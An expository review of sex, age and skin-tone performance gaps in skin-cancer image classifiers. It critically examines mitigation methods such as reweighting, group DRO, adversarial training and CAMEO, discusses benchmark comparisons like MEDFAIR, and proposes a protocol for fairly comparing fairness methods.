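
Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct diagnosis for an image of a melanoma, so the diagnosis loss is 0.11. The table compares features that lead the sex head to assign the correct sex a probability of 0.8 with features that lead it to assign each sex 0.5.

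| | Correct sex at 0.8 | Correct sex at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute loss | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Reinforcing total | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Adversarial total, λ = 5 | −1.01 | −3.36 |

The reinforcing loss is lower when the features reveal the patient's sex, and the adversarial loss is lower when they hide it.

### Sex gaps followed the mix, but age gaps did not

In the sex experiments, overall AUC was between 0.79 and 0.85 for all three methods. When women made up 25% of the training data or less, all three worked better for men. Under standard training, results for men and women were similar when women made up 50%, 75% or 95% of the data. Results were better for women only when the training data contained no men, and this gap was smaller than the gap in favour of men after training on men only.

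The classifier worked as well for men as for women when men made up only 5% of the training images (about 176), but it worked less well for women even when they made up 25% (about 882). A shortage of images alone cannot explain this difference. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that the networks overfit to cues specific to men, but they did not identify these cues.

In the age experiments, AUC was highest for patients aged 50 and under and lowest for those over 80, whatever the training mix, even in the older dataset, which had only 117 training images from the youngest band and 822 from the oldest. A shortage of older patients therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But the older dataset was smaller overall and had no more patients over 80 than the balanced one, so the experiment does not show whether several thousand more images would help these patients.

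Raumanns and colleagues suspect that wrinkles and pigment changes in older skin hide signs of cancer. The youngest age band's advantage may also come from its width. It covers five decades, and its malignant lesions cluster near age 50, while its benign lesions come from patients of all ages in the band. Suppose the average patient age in this band is 30 for benign lesions and 47 for malignant ones. A model that could only tell younger skin from older skin would classify many of these lesions correctly, but that ability would be almost useless in a ten-year band. Repeating the comparison with only the patients aged 41 to 50 from the youngest band would show how much of its advantage comes from its width.

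The mix of diagnoses may also differ by age. The researchers balanced benign and malignant lesions but not the individual diagnoses. If older patients more often have seborrhoeic keratoses, harmless growths that can resemble melanoma, their lesions would be harder to classify even if ageing skin did not obscure them.

### How much the two alternative methods helped

The study's abstract says that the reinforcing and adversarial methods narrowed or eliminated sex gaps in balanced and female-majority data. But standard training produced no gap at 50%, 75% or 95% women, so there was little to eliminate. The discussion section is more cautious and reports a correction only for the adversarial method, after women-only training. At 75% women, the adversarial model worked better for men, whereas standard training showed no gap.

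Raumanns and colleagues ran no significance tests because they had few observations. Each test set had about 316 malignant and 316 benign lesions per sex. With AUCs near 0.82, the difference in AUC between men and women has a 95% margin of error of about 0.05 in one test set. Five seeds reduce this uncertainty less than five independent datasets would, because the test sets come from the same archive and can share patients.

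An earlier version of the sex experiment, *Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness* (Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues, 2024), did test for statistical significance, using five of the seven mixes. The reinforcing method had no significant effect on the sex gap. The adversarial method, with λ set to 5, reduced the gap significantly only when the model was trained on women alone. Support for both methods was therefore weak, even though the study used a lenient threshold, marking p-values up to 0.1 as significant.

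The 2026 study also weakened its comparisons between the methods by choosing training settings that suited the standard model and reusing them for the other two, which may have put those two at a disadvantage. Running the adversarial model in different software weakened the comparisons further.

### What the sex and age predictions show

Raumanns and colleagues examined the second head of the reinforcing model to find out why the method sometimes failed. They measured its AUC for sex and its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth. A perfect Brier score is 0, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25.

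| Women in training data | AUC for predicting sex | Brier score, women | Brier score, men | Diagnosis worked better for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.644 | 0.959 | 0.001 | Men |
| 25% | 0.682 | 0.730 | 0.028 | Men |
| 50% | 0.732 | 0.234 | 0.238 | Neither |
| 75% | 0.691 | 0.040 | 0.645 | Neither |
| 95% | 0.612 | 0.001 | 0.948 | Neither |

They argue that the method needs a head that can recognise sex, and that it fails in male-majority data because there are too few women to learn from. The results do not fit this explanation well. The head had its lowest AUC, 0.612, when trained on 95% women, where there was no gap in diagnosis. The extreme Brier scores mostly reflect the training mix, since a head trained on 95% men will give nearly every patient a high probability of being male. Even on balanced data, the Brier scores were barely better than those from always predicting 50%.

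The age head is harder to interpret. Across all patients, the correlation between predicted and true age was 0.32 to 0.52, depending on the training mix. It was 0.35 to 0.71 in the youngest band and about 0.1 or less in the others. Low correlations are to be expected in narrow bands, because the patients' ages hardly vary. If r is the correlation across all ages and the prediction errors are similar at every age, the correlation within a band is about:

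r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here u is the standard deviation of age within the band divided by the standard deviation across all patients. In a ten-year band with evenly spread ages, the standard deviation is 2.9 years. If the standard deviation across all patients is 17 years, u is 0.17, and an overall correlation of 0.52 becomes 0.10 within the band. The low figures therefore do not show that the network failed to recognise age in older patients.

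The researchers take the highest figure, 0.71, as a sign that the model relied on age as a shortcut. But a head trained to predict age can succeed even if the diagnosis doesn't depend on age. Because malignant lesions in the youngest band cluster near age 50, recognising cancer would also help the head predict age.

### Different patterns in other data

Raumanns and colleagues also tested their models, without retraining, on the smartphone photographs of PAD-UFES-20 and on DERM7PT, an Italian collection of 1,011 dermoscopic cases. AUC fell on both datasets, with a larger drop on the photographs. On PAD-UFES-20, the sex gaps were less closely related to the ratio of men to women in the training data, and on DERM7PT, results for men and women were more similar. On both datasets, adversarial models trained mostly on women worked better for women, unlike on ISIC.

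DERM7PT does not include patients' ages. On PAD-UFES-20, the youngest patients again had the best results, and the four older age bands were similar to one another. The oldest band has only 39 benign and 108 malignant lesions, so an AUC of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.61 to 0.79. With an interval that wide, a steady decline with age could easily go unnoticed.

*Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection* compared models trained directly on PAD-UFES-20 with five mixes of patients, from no women to only women. A ResNet-50 had an average AUC of 0.76 for men and 0.72 for women, and the mix had no statistically significant effect. A simpler model using ten measurements, such as asymmetry and colour, had no significant sex gap. However, the researchers tested the 50 trained networks on only two sets of 104 patients, or at most 208 different people, and the significance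 test treated the networks' results as independent. The gap could partly reflect which men and women were in those two sets.

### Does a larger dataset remove the gap?

In *Does sex matter?* (2022), Sies, Winkler and colleagues tested Moleanalyzer Pro, a skin cancer classifier sold in Europe, on 773 dermoscopic images from women and 776 from men.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 87.0% | 87.1% |
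| Specificity | 98.7% | 96.9% |
| AUC | 0.984 | 0.979 |

The difference in AUC was not statistically significant, and Sies and colleagues concluded that there was no sex-related bias. This is good evidence against a large gap, but judging by the published intervals, there were only about 162 cancers per sex, so the true sensitivities could still differ by about seven percentage points. The specificities correspond to about 8 false alarms among 611 benign images from women and 19 among 613 from men. A simple test gives a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence of a gap because there were several measures to compare.

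Raumanns and colleagues suggest that dataset size explains why their results differ. They trained on about 3,500 images, while *Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology Image Analysis*, a review, reports more than 150,000 for Moleanalyzer Pro. *Robustness of a convolutional neural network trained on dermoscopic images* gives 129,487 for the same product. Either number of images could be varied enough to make the classifier rely less on cues specific to one sex. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) also found age and sex gaps below 2% with 32,259 ISIC images.

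But the proportion of women in the training data may explain the difference on its own. Sies and colleagues found that most public image collections had about 40% women. This figure does not describe the product's own training data, but a similar mix would fall between the 25% at which Raumanns and colleagues found a gap and the 50% at which they found none. A model trained on a small dataset with 40% women might show no gap either. None of these studies varied the size of the dataset while keeping the mix constant. An experiment could do this by training models on 3,500, 15,000 and 30,000 images, each set with 25% women. If the gap shrank as the dataset grew, that would support the size explanation.

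### Testing for a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. Surgeons' pen marks around suspicious lesions are a well-known example in skin images. Age can also act as a shortcut. If most acne patients in the training data are young, a classifier may miss acne in older people.

Because age can also be medically useful, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, count the use of an attribute as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance. Their test has four steps:

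1. Train the classifier, freeze its encoder and train a simple model to predict age from the features. A smaller error means that the features contain more information about age.
2. Retrain the classifier with an added age head. Positive weights on this head increase the age information in the features, and negative weights reduce it, as in adversarial training. The researchers used 25 weights and five random seeds, giving 125 models.
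3. Measure each model's error in predicting age and its fairness gap. For the gap, the researchers used the average change in the true and false positive rates with each year of age, on a logistic scale.
4. Discard models that perform too poorly and calculate the rank correlation between the age error and the fairness gap. A negative correlation means that models with less age information are fairer, which indicates a shortcut.

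Brown and colleagues checked the method on chest X-rays by deliberately creating a shortcut. They removed images until patients with fluid around the lungs were 11 years older on average than the others. The correlation was then −0.67, compared with −0.22 in the original data, where the age difference was about three years. After they balanced the ages, it was 0.12 and not statistically significant.

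The amount of age information alone did not reliably indicate how fair a model was. Among models that predicted age with a similar error (8.5 to 9.5 years), the gap was 24 times as large with the biased dataset as with the balanced one.

The researchers then tested a skin-condition classifier on acne. The acne patients were 18.6 years younger on average than the others, and the classifier's features predicted age to within 9.6 years. The classifier was less sensitive for acne in older patients, with performance differing by up to 53% per decade of age. But the correlation between age-prediction error and unfairness was −0.18 (p = 0.07), and Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut did not appear to be the main cause of the gap.

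This conclusion is tentative. The correlation for acne is close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut in the original X-ray data. Its p-value implies that about 100 models entered the calculation, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.36 to 0.02, so the data are compatible with no shortcut or a moderate one. The gap may also exist because acne looks different in older patients, or because their labels or images are worse.

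*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a stronger link in chest X-rays, where models whose features contained more information about age, sex or race tended to have larger gaps (correlations of 0.59 to 0.82). These models also differed in other training settings, which could have affected both the information in the features and the size of the gaps. The acne result is a reason to run the test for each skin condition instead of assuming that the X-ray findings apply.

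Shortcut testing also has practical limits. It requires retraining many models that vary widely in how much age information they encode. It does not measure how much of the gap a shortcut causes, and it can mislead if the subgroups are too small to measure the gap reliably.

### A sequence of checks

A developer can start with checks that need no retraining. Labels come first because errors in the test labels can distort every later comparison.

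| Check | What to do | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Labels | Have experts rediagnose a random sample from each subgroup without seeing the original label, using biopsy results where possible | More errors in the worse-served subgroup, and a smaller gap after correction |
| 2. Image quality | Compare subgroups among images with the same camera type, focus and lighting | The gap shrinks within each quality level |
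| 3. Condition mix | Compare subgroups condition by condition, or weight them to the same mix | The gap shrinks when the conditions match |
| 4. Training share | Retrain with different shares of the subgroup but the same total size, and use the same test patients | The gap shrinks as the share rises |
| 5. Shortcuts | Vary how much information about the attribute the features contain | The gap shrinks with less information, while accuracy holds |

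Label errors can create a false gap. Suppose a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity in both sexes, but 10% of the lesions labelled melanoma in women are really moles. Its measured sensitivity in women is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 15% = 82.5%, which is 7.5 points too low. An easier check for label errors is to compare how often experts disagree in each group. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found similar disagreement in most subgroups for chest X-rays and concluded that label errors were probably not a major cause of its gaps. But experts can agree on a wrong diagnosis, as dermatologists' votes on biopsied lesions have shown.

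Errors in training labels do not always harm the subgroup in which they occur. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative. Performance fell significantly only in datasets where a network could distinguish the groups with an AUC of at least 0.9. In the other datasets, the correct labels in the other group mostly made up for the errors. Correcting the training labels and retraining is therefore the only direct way to measure the effect of the errors.

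**Image quality.** Lotfinia and colleagues describe a chest X-ray study in which choosing a separate threshold for each X-ray view reduced a gap between racial groups. The equivalent for skin images would be to compare patients photographed with the same type of camera. If image quality explains the gap, better photographs may help more than a new training method.

*Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) notes that skin tone and disease prevalence often change together when a classifier moves to an underserved population. The study found that features from cancer-specialised models did not group unfamiliar conditions well, even before anyone trained a classifier on those features. A poor result in a clinic with darker-skinned patients may therefore come from rashes and infections that are new to the model. Broad categories can hide such differences in performance. For example, *Artificial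 Intelligence in Dermatology Image Analysis* reports that Moleanalyzer Pro did well on most types of melanoma but less well on those under the nails and on mucous membranes.

Raising the share of women in a dataset of fixed size also raises their number, so to separate the two effects, the developer can keep the number of women constant and add men. If results for women stay the same while results for men improve, the women probably need more images. If results for women get worse, the imbalance itself is harmful, and giving women's images more weight in training may help. Small datasets need several random splits, because the result of one unusual split can be mistaken for an effect of the sex ratio.

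The check for shortcuts comes last because it takes the most computation and because the other causes can also produce a gap that depends on age or sex. A positive result supports trying a method that reduces the information about age or sex, as long as accuracy does not drop. Failing to find a shortcut with a small test set does not rule one out.

A gap can have several causes at once, so a developer should correct the largest one and then measure the gap again. If the gap remains after all five checks, the condition may simply be harder to recognise in that subgroup, a possibility that *No Fair Lunch* (2023) also raises.

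Anatomy should not be the default explanation for a gap. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) describes experiments on chest X-rays in which sex gaps appeared to come from features of the datasets, possibly including label errors and recording quality, rather than from physical differences. For a skin condition, a developer could test the anatomical explanation by asking dermatologists to classify the same images. If they also do worse in that subgroup but improve with a dermoscopic image or an in-person examination, the photograph probably lacks the necessary information.

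## Changing how the model is trained

Standard training minimises the average loss over all training images, so a subgroup with 1% of the images has about 1% of the influence. Developers can try to reduce a fairness gap by changing what training minimises, how the network is built, or which images it learns from. Papers that introduce such methods usually report a smaller gap, but none of the methods has reliably beaten well-tuned standard training in large comparisons.

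### Giving a small group more weight

Reweighting replaces the average over patients with an average over groups. If L(g) is the average loss in group g and there are K groups, training minimises:

(1/K) Σ L(g)

In a dataset of N patients divided into K groups, each patient in a group of size n gets a weight of N/(K × n). For example, if 40 of 4,000 patients are older, each older patient gets a weight of 4,000/(2 × 40) = 50, and each of the other 3,960 gets 4,000/(2 × 3,960) ≈ 0.505.

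The cost is a noisier average. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision, if losses vary equally in both groups:

(Σw)²/Σw² = 4,000²/(40 × 50² + 3,960 × 0.505²) ≈ 158

The network still learns from all 4,000 images, but half of the loss depends on 40 people. One wrong diagnosis among them has as much effect as 99 among the others. A smaller weight reduces the effective sample size much less. If older patients count ten times as much as the others, they make up 9% of the loss instead of 1%, and the effective sample size is about 2,390.

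*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) points out that resampling has the same objective. It draws equal numbers of images from each group for every training batch instead of changing the weights. In the example, the network would see each older patient about 50 times in 4,000 draws, which makes it easy to memorise those patients. Weights can also vary with a continuous attribute, as in the skin-tone method of Paxton and colleagues, which had mixed results.

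### Optimising for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) sets the weights by loss instead of group size. It looks for the network with the smallest value of:

max over g of L(g)

For each batch, the algorithm calculates the average loss L(g) in each group g, multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × L(g)), and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the network using the weighted losses. A larger η makes the weights change faster. With η = 1, equal starting weights, and losses of 0.9 in older patients and 0.3 in younger ones, the new weights are 0.65 and 0.35.

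Group DRO can help a large group that the classifier serves badly, which resampling would ignore. But a group can also have a high loss because its recorded diagnoses are wrong or its photographs are poor. Group DRO then keeps raising that group's weight, although the network learns nothing useful from it. Large networks cause another problem, because they can fit every training image almost perfectly. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, even if the network does badly on new patients from one of them. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, meaning penalties that stop the network from fitting the training images too closely.

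### Hiding the group from the features

Adversarial training removes information about an attribute, such as sex or age, from the encoder's features. Raumanns and colleagues tried it for both, with weak results. It can also remove information needed for diagnosis. If 10% of older patients and 2% of younger ones have cancer, any feature that helps predict cancer also carries some information about age. Conditional methods avoid this problem by removing information about the attribute only among patients with the same diagnosis.

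Even strong conditional alignment leaves some information about sex in a model's features. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested how well a second model could predict sex from the features of chest X-ray classifiers. Under standard training, the AUC was about 0.98. Strong conditional alignment reduced it to 0.59 for a classifier that detects fluid in the lungs and 0.62 for one that detects enlarged hearts. None of the 18 sets of features from conditional methods met the study's criterion for near-chance prediction.

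CIRCLe applies the idea to skin colour. Pakzad (2024), in *Addressing Fairness and Data Limitations in Dermatological Diagnosis through Color-Invariant Representation Learning*, describes the steps:

1. The encoder turns a photograph into features r, and the classifier predicts the diagnosis from them.
2. A generative network changes the photograph to a randomly chosen different Fitzpatrick type.
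3. The encoder turns the altered photograph into features r′.
4. Training minimises the diagnosis loss plus λ times the distance between r and r′.

The setting λ controls how strongly training penalises features that change with skin colour. Pakzad tested CIRCLe on 114 conditions in Fitzpatrick17k, with five data splits and six network designs. In all six designs, adding the penalty raised accuracy and narrowed its spread across the six skin types. Pakzad also compared CIRCLe with a stronger baseline than the dataset's original one, which makes the result more convincing.

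The method works only if the altered photograph still shows the same disease. Inflammation that looks red on light skin often looks purple, brown or grey on dark skin, so changing the colour of the surrounding skin may not produce a realistic image. If the generated images are wrong, the penalty trains the encoder to ignore real signs of disease.

### Group-specific layers, pruning and learning in sequence

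Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature x using its mean μ and standard deviation σ in the current batch:

γ × (x − μ)/σ + β

Batch normalisation subtracts a feature's mean μ, divides by its standard deviation σ, then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. *FairAdaBN* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) gave each group its own μ, σ, γ and β while sharing the rest of the network. If a feature averages 10 on light skin and 6 on dark skin, with a standard deviation of 2 in both, values of 12 on light skin and 8 on dark skin both become 1 before γ and β are applied. With shared normalisation and 70% light-skin images, they would become about 1.2 and −0.3. The clinic must know each patient's group to use the right normalisation layer.

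FairAdaBN also adds a penalty for differences between groups in how often the classifier predicts each condition. This pushes the model towards demographic parity, which is a poor goal when the groups have different rates of disease.

FairPrune starts from a trained classifier and removes parameters that matter much more to the better-served group than to the worse-served one. To find them, the developer estimates how much each group's loss would rise if a parameter θ were set to zero. Near the end of training, this rise is about ½hθ², where h measures how sharply the group's loss curves as θ changes. Pruning narrows the gap mainly by making the classifier perform worse for the better-served group. Xu and colleagues point out that it also takes extra time after the original training.

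Luo and Gu (2024), in *FairDD*, trained on one group after another:

1. Train the network on the first group and store up to 300 of its images.
2. Copy the network. The copy, called the teacher, stays fixed while the original learns the second group.
3. Mix stored images with new ones by blending pairs of pictures and their labels.
4. Penalise the network for departing from the teacher's predictions on stored images, and for predicting conditions at different rates in the two groups.
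5. Pull the features of images with the same diagnosis together.

Steps 2 to 4 are meant to prevent the network from forgetting the first group, but the order of the groups still had a large effect. In tests on Fitzpatrick17k, the equalised-odds gap was 6.0 points when training started with dark skin and 12.1 points, worse than with standard training, when it started with light skin. Xu and colleagues had found that standard training performed worse on light skin in this dataset, so starting with dark skin may work better because the network then learns the group with worse performance last.

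The table compares the methods on Fitzpatrick17k, where the groups are skin types I to III and IV to VI, and on ISIC 2019. All figures are averages, in percent or percentage points. Xu and colleagues ran each of their methods three times.

| Training method | Fitzpatrick17k accuracy | Fitzpatrick17k equalised-odds gap | ISIC 2019 accuracy | ISIC 2019 equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.5 | 10.5 | 92.5 | 6.0 |
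| Resampling | 87.7 | 10.8 | 92.8 | 5.8 |
| Separate model for each group | 86.3 | 9.7 | 92.4 | 7.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.6 | 8.2 | 91.9 | 6.6 |
| Conditional alignment (CFair) | 87.9 | 10.2 | 87.4 | 10.8 |
| FairAdaBN | 84.7 | 7.7 | 89.1 | 4.8 |
| FairDD | 86.5 | 5.7 | 90.7 | 4.2 |

FairAdaBN's 2.8-point improvement on Fitzpatrick17k is uncertain. Its gap had a standard deviation of 4.0 points over the three runs, so the standard error of the improvement is about 2.3 points. The drop in performance on ISIC 2019 is clearer. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points, and F1, a score that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 82.6 to 74.2.

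FairDD's improvement of 4.9 points on Fitzpatrick17k is large compared with the variation between runs. The ISIC 2019 comparison is harder to trust because Luo and Gu name age as the attribute, but their figures for the earlier methods are identical to those of Xu and colleagues, who compared men and women. Either the age label is a mistake or the table compares gaps between different groups.

### Methods that need no group labels

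Some methods do not require the patient's group during training. Just Train Twice, for example, trains one model, finds the training images it gets wrong, and trains a second model with extra weight on those images. This can help badly served groups if many of the errors are on images of their patients. But the errors can also include images labelled with the wrong diagnosis, which then get extra weight too.

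*Achieve Fairness without Demographics for Dermatological Disease Diagnosis* (2024) presents a method that separates disease features from patient features. The method uses automatically drawn outlines of the diseased skin to improve the disease features. The paper reports better fairness than competing methods on two skin datasets.

Stochastic weight averaging densely (SWAD) averages the network's parameters over many training steps. The averaged parameters tend to lie in a region where small changes barely affect the loss, which often helps the network perform better on unfamiliar data.

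These methods reduce the need for group labels but do not remove it. Alloula and colleagues note that many of them still use group labels to choose settings, and every developer needs the labels to measure the gap between groups.

### Repainting the background with CAMEO

A classifier may use the healthy skin around a lesion as a shortcut. Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, tried to prevent this by repainting that skin in the training images. Their method finds the lesion with heat maps, which score how much each pixel contributed to a classifier's prediction:

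1. Train a classifier and compute heat maps for its training images. Add faint noise to each image and check whether the heat map changes.
2. Delete the part of the heat maps that covers the usual position of a measuring ruler. Combine two types of map and keep the highest-scoring pixels as the lesion.
3. Leave the lesion unchanged and repaint everything else as textured synthetic skin of types I to VI. Images with unstable heat maps get two repainted copies, and the others get one.
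4. Train a new classifier on the original and repainted images with the usual average loss.

The task was to distinguish melanoma from other lesions in HAM10000. Changing only the background colour flipped the decision in 19.8% of comparisons for a classifier trained on balanced data, and in 5.4% for CAMEO. Over five training runs, swapping backgrounds reduced average accuracy by 8.2 points for the classifier trained on balanced data and 2.1 points for CAMEO. This is good evidence that repainting makes the classifier rely less on the background.

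The heat maps do not explain the improvement. A version with random backgrounds that did not look like skin scored 0.816 on the swapped test images, versus 0.810 for CAMEO. A simple brightness threshold also matched dermatologists' lesion outlines better than the heat maps did.

Attia and Mukherjee also tested 100 real images of dark skin from the ISIC archive, half of them melanomas. A filter marked 37 of these as too different from the training data. The last two columns convert the published accuracies into counts.

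| Classifier | Accuracy on HAM10000 | Accuracy on dark skin | Correct among 63 familiar images | Correct among 37 unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all 6,998 training images | 0.743 | 0.82 | 54 | 28 |
| Standard, balanced set of 1,548 images | 0.848 | 0.64 | 51 | 13 |
| CAMEO, balanced set plus repainted copies | 0.836 | 0.66 | 50 | 16 |

CAMEO correctly classified only two more dark-skin images than the balanced baseline, and 16 fewer than the classifier trained on all the images. That classifier got 28 of the 37 unfamiliar images right, so they could be classified, although Attia and Mukherjee argue that a model should not be penalised for images unlike its training data. Balancing melanomas with other lesions required discarding 5,450 training images, which may have reduced accuracy on dark skin more than the repainting improved it.

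The test set is small, and CAMEO's accuracy of 66% has a 95% interval of about 56% to 75%. The experiment supports repainting as a way to remove a background shortcut, but it does not show a benefit for patients with dark skin.

### MEDFAIR found no reliable winner

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared standard training with ten alternatives on ten medical datasets, including HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k. The alternatives included resampling, group DRO, three adversarial methods and SWAD. For each method, dataset and attribute, the study used an automated search to try 20 combinations of settings, then ran the chosen combination with three random seeds. It trained more than 7,000 models in total.

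When the methods were ranked on each of 18 combinations of dataset and attribute, no method's average rank was significantly better than that of standard training on overall AUC, worst-group AUC or the AUC gap. The same was true on data from other sources.

SWAD came closest to a statistically significant improvement over standard training, with an average rank for worst-group AUC of 2.8 compared with 5.1. With 11 methods and 18 comparisons, a difference must be about 3.6 ranks to be significant, so the test could miss a moderate benefit. SWAD raised overall performance more than it reduced inequality, and its average rank for the gap between groups was worse than that of standard training.

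The results for skin images show why a method can look successful in one paper and fail in the next:

| Method | HAM10000 by age: worst-group AUC | HAM10000 by age: gap | Fitzpatrick17k by skin type: worst-group AUC | Fitzpatrick17k by skin type: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.5 | 14.7 | 90.7 | 3.7 |
| Resampling | 82.7 | 9.7 | 88.3 | 6.2 |
| Group DRO | 80.0 | 13.0 | 90.0 | 5.7 |
| Adversarial (LAFTR) | 80.0 | 11.6 | 86.5 | 8.0 |
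| SWAD | 86.7 | 5.7 | 90.9 | 6.8 |

Nine of the ten alternatives improved worst-group AUC for age in HAM10000, but all ten widened the skin-type gap in Fitzpatrick17k. Almost any of them could therefore have looked successful in a study that tested only on HAM10000.

The skin results also have weaknesses. Zong and colleagues counted basal cell carcinoma as benign in HAM10000, although it is a cancer. They also split the images at random without patient identifiers, so images of the same lesion could appear in both training and test data.

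Changing how the final model was selected had a clearer effect than changing the training method. Developers usually keep the version with the best overall validation result. Under standard training, keeping the version with the best worst-group AUC instead significantly improved worst-group AUC on the test data, without a significant loss in overall AUC.

### Later comparisons

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, compared 13 alternatives with standard training on seven image datasets. They tuned every method, including the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters), separately on each dataset and averaged the results of five runs. Again, many of the fairness methods did not reliably beat well-tuned standard training.

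Two of the datasets and several methods also appear in MEDFAIR. The table shows how many points each method changed worst-group AUC by, compared with standard training in the same study.

| Method | Age, Zong and colleagues | Age, Tan and colleagues | Skin type, Zong and colleagues | Skin type, Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | +5.2 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +0.6 |
| Group DRO | +2.5 | −0.7 | −0.7 | +1.7 |
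| Adversarial (LAFTR) | +2.5 | −3.0 | −4.2 | +1.3 |

Five of the six pairs of results have opposite signs. The studies used different network settings and may have divided the groups differently, so neither is an exact replication of the other. But a developer could not use either study to predict which of these methods would help on another skin dataset.

RandAugment gave the most consistent improvement. It applies random changes, such as rotation and altered contrast, to the training images regardless of the patient's group. On Fitzpatrick17k, it raised worst-group AUC from 88.4 to 90.2 and reduced the gap between groups from 2.9 to 2.5 points. On HAM10000, worst-group AUC stayed at 84.7 while the gap between age groups grew from 4.1 to 5.0 points, so only the better-served group benefited.

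The 2026 results therefore support MEDFAIR's main conclusion. They also suggest a sensible order of work for developers, tuning standard training first, then adding image augmentation, and only then trying a specialised fairness method.

### Balancing the wrong groups

Alloula and colleagues tested whether the results are inconsistent because developers often balance the groups with unequal performance instead of the groups that cause the inequality. In one experiment, they trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They selected training images so that the presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 95% of cases for one sex and 80% for the other. The test images had no such pattern, so a classifier that relied on pacemakers would fail.

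Giving both sexes equal weight does not solve this problem, because pacemakers still match the diagnosis in 87.5% of the weighted training data. Giving equal weight to each combination of pacemaker and diagnosis removes the match. The researchers built the same structure into three other datasets and averaged the results of resampling and group DRO:

| Groups used in training | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy gap |
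|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| The groups with unequal performance, such as the sexes | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Combinations of the shortcut and the label | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Combinations of the shortcut, the label and the groups with unequal performance | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

All four rows report performance across the groups in the second row. Balancing only these groups did not help the worse-served group, but balancing the shortcut against the label did. Also including the groups in that balancing gave the best result. An equivalent problem in skin images would be a ruler that appears next to most of the men's melanomas but fewer of the women's.

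The experiments covered only shortcuts that the researchers had created, so they already knew the cause of the gap. Balancing may still help if a group has too few images. The results show why a developer should look for the cause of a gap before choosing a method. Small errors in the group labels mattered less, and performance fell noticeably only when more than 10% of the labels were wrong.

### Why single papers report gains that comparisons do not

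Many papers compare a carefully tuned new method with a weak version of standard training. Tan and colleagues found that the optimiser, its learning rate and the pretrained weights all affected both accuracy and fairness. If researchers choose these settings to suit the new method, or use the same ones for every method, part of the apparent gain may come from the settings. The choice of baseline also matters a lot, as CAMEO looks slightly better than one standard classifier on dark skin but far worse than another.

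Choosing settings by their results on the test set exaggerates the gain further. Suppose a method has no effect, but the measured gap varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The smallest gap in 20 runs will be about 3.7 points below the average. Using a separate validation set reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. In the study by Tan and colleagues, a method that retrains only the last layer improved results for both groups on the validation data of all seven datasets, but on the test data of only two.

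Attia and Mukherjee trained CAMEO and its balanced baseline with five random seeds, but trained the three competing methods with only one. A single seed can't show how much of a gain is due to chance, so a difference of one or two points between CAMEO and those methods means little.

Small groups make all these problems worse. A random tenth of the Fitzpatrick17k images includes only about six malignant lesions on type VI skin, so one changed prediction can move sensitivity for that group by 17 points. The measured gap also depends on the number of groups. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification* (2025), dividing patients into six skin-tone groups instead of three raised the equalised-odds gap by 8 to 11 points for four networks, although the predictions were the same. Gaps from papers that group patients differently are therefore not comparable.

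Duplicate images can also reward memorisation. Xu and colleagues, for example, split the whole of Fitzpatrick17k at random, including its many duplicates.

Finally, some methods narrow the gaps between groups by lowering performance, known as levelling down. MCDP, one of the methods in the study by Tan and colleagues, penalises differences in predictions between groups. On HAM10000, it raised the equalised-odds score from 86.8 to 99.5 out of 100 and narrowed the AUC gap by a point. But overall AUC fell from 88.4 to 83.0 and worst-group AUC from 84.7 to 80.3, which equalised odds alone would not show.

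Combined scores can hide the same problem. Xu and colleagues proposed a score that subtracts the relative change in the gap from the relative change in accuracy. Halving a gap from 1 point to 0.5 adds 50 percentage points to this score, so accuracy could fall from 88% to 45% and the score would still be positive.

### A protocol for comparing methods

A fair comparison gives every method the same data, tuning effort and selection rule:

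1. Remove duplicates and split the data by patient. Choose the groups, the main measure and the largest acceptable loss in any group before training. Keep the test set closed until step 6.
2. Tune standard training first, including the optimiser, learning rate, pretrained weights and image augmentation. Use all available images in at least one baseline, even if another uses a balanced subset.
3. Give each fairness method the same number of trials, for example 20 combinations of settings. Choose methods that address the suspected cause of the gap.
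4. Select every model by the same rule, such as the best worst-group AUC on the validation set. If the smallest group has few patients, average this result over several training and validation splits.
5. Retrain each selected model with at least five seeds. Add a control that removes the supposedly active part of the method, such as random group labels for reweighting or random backgrounds for CAMEO.
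6. Open the test set once. Report every group's performance for every method, including the ones that failed, and compare methods on the same patients.
7. Adopt a method only if the worst-served group improves by more than chance would explain and no other group loses more than the limit from step 1. Otherwise, keep the tuned standard model.

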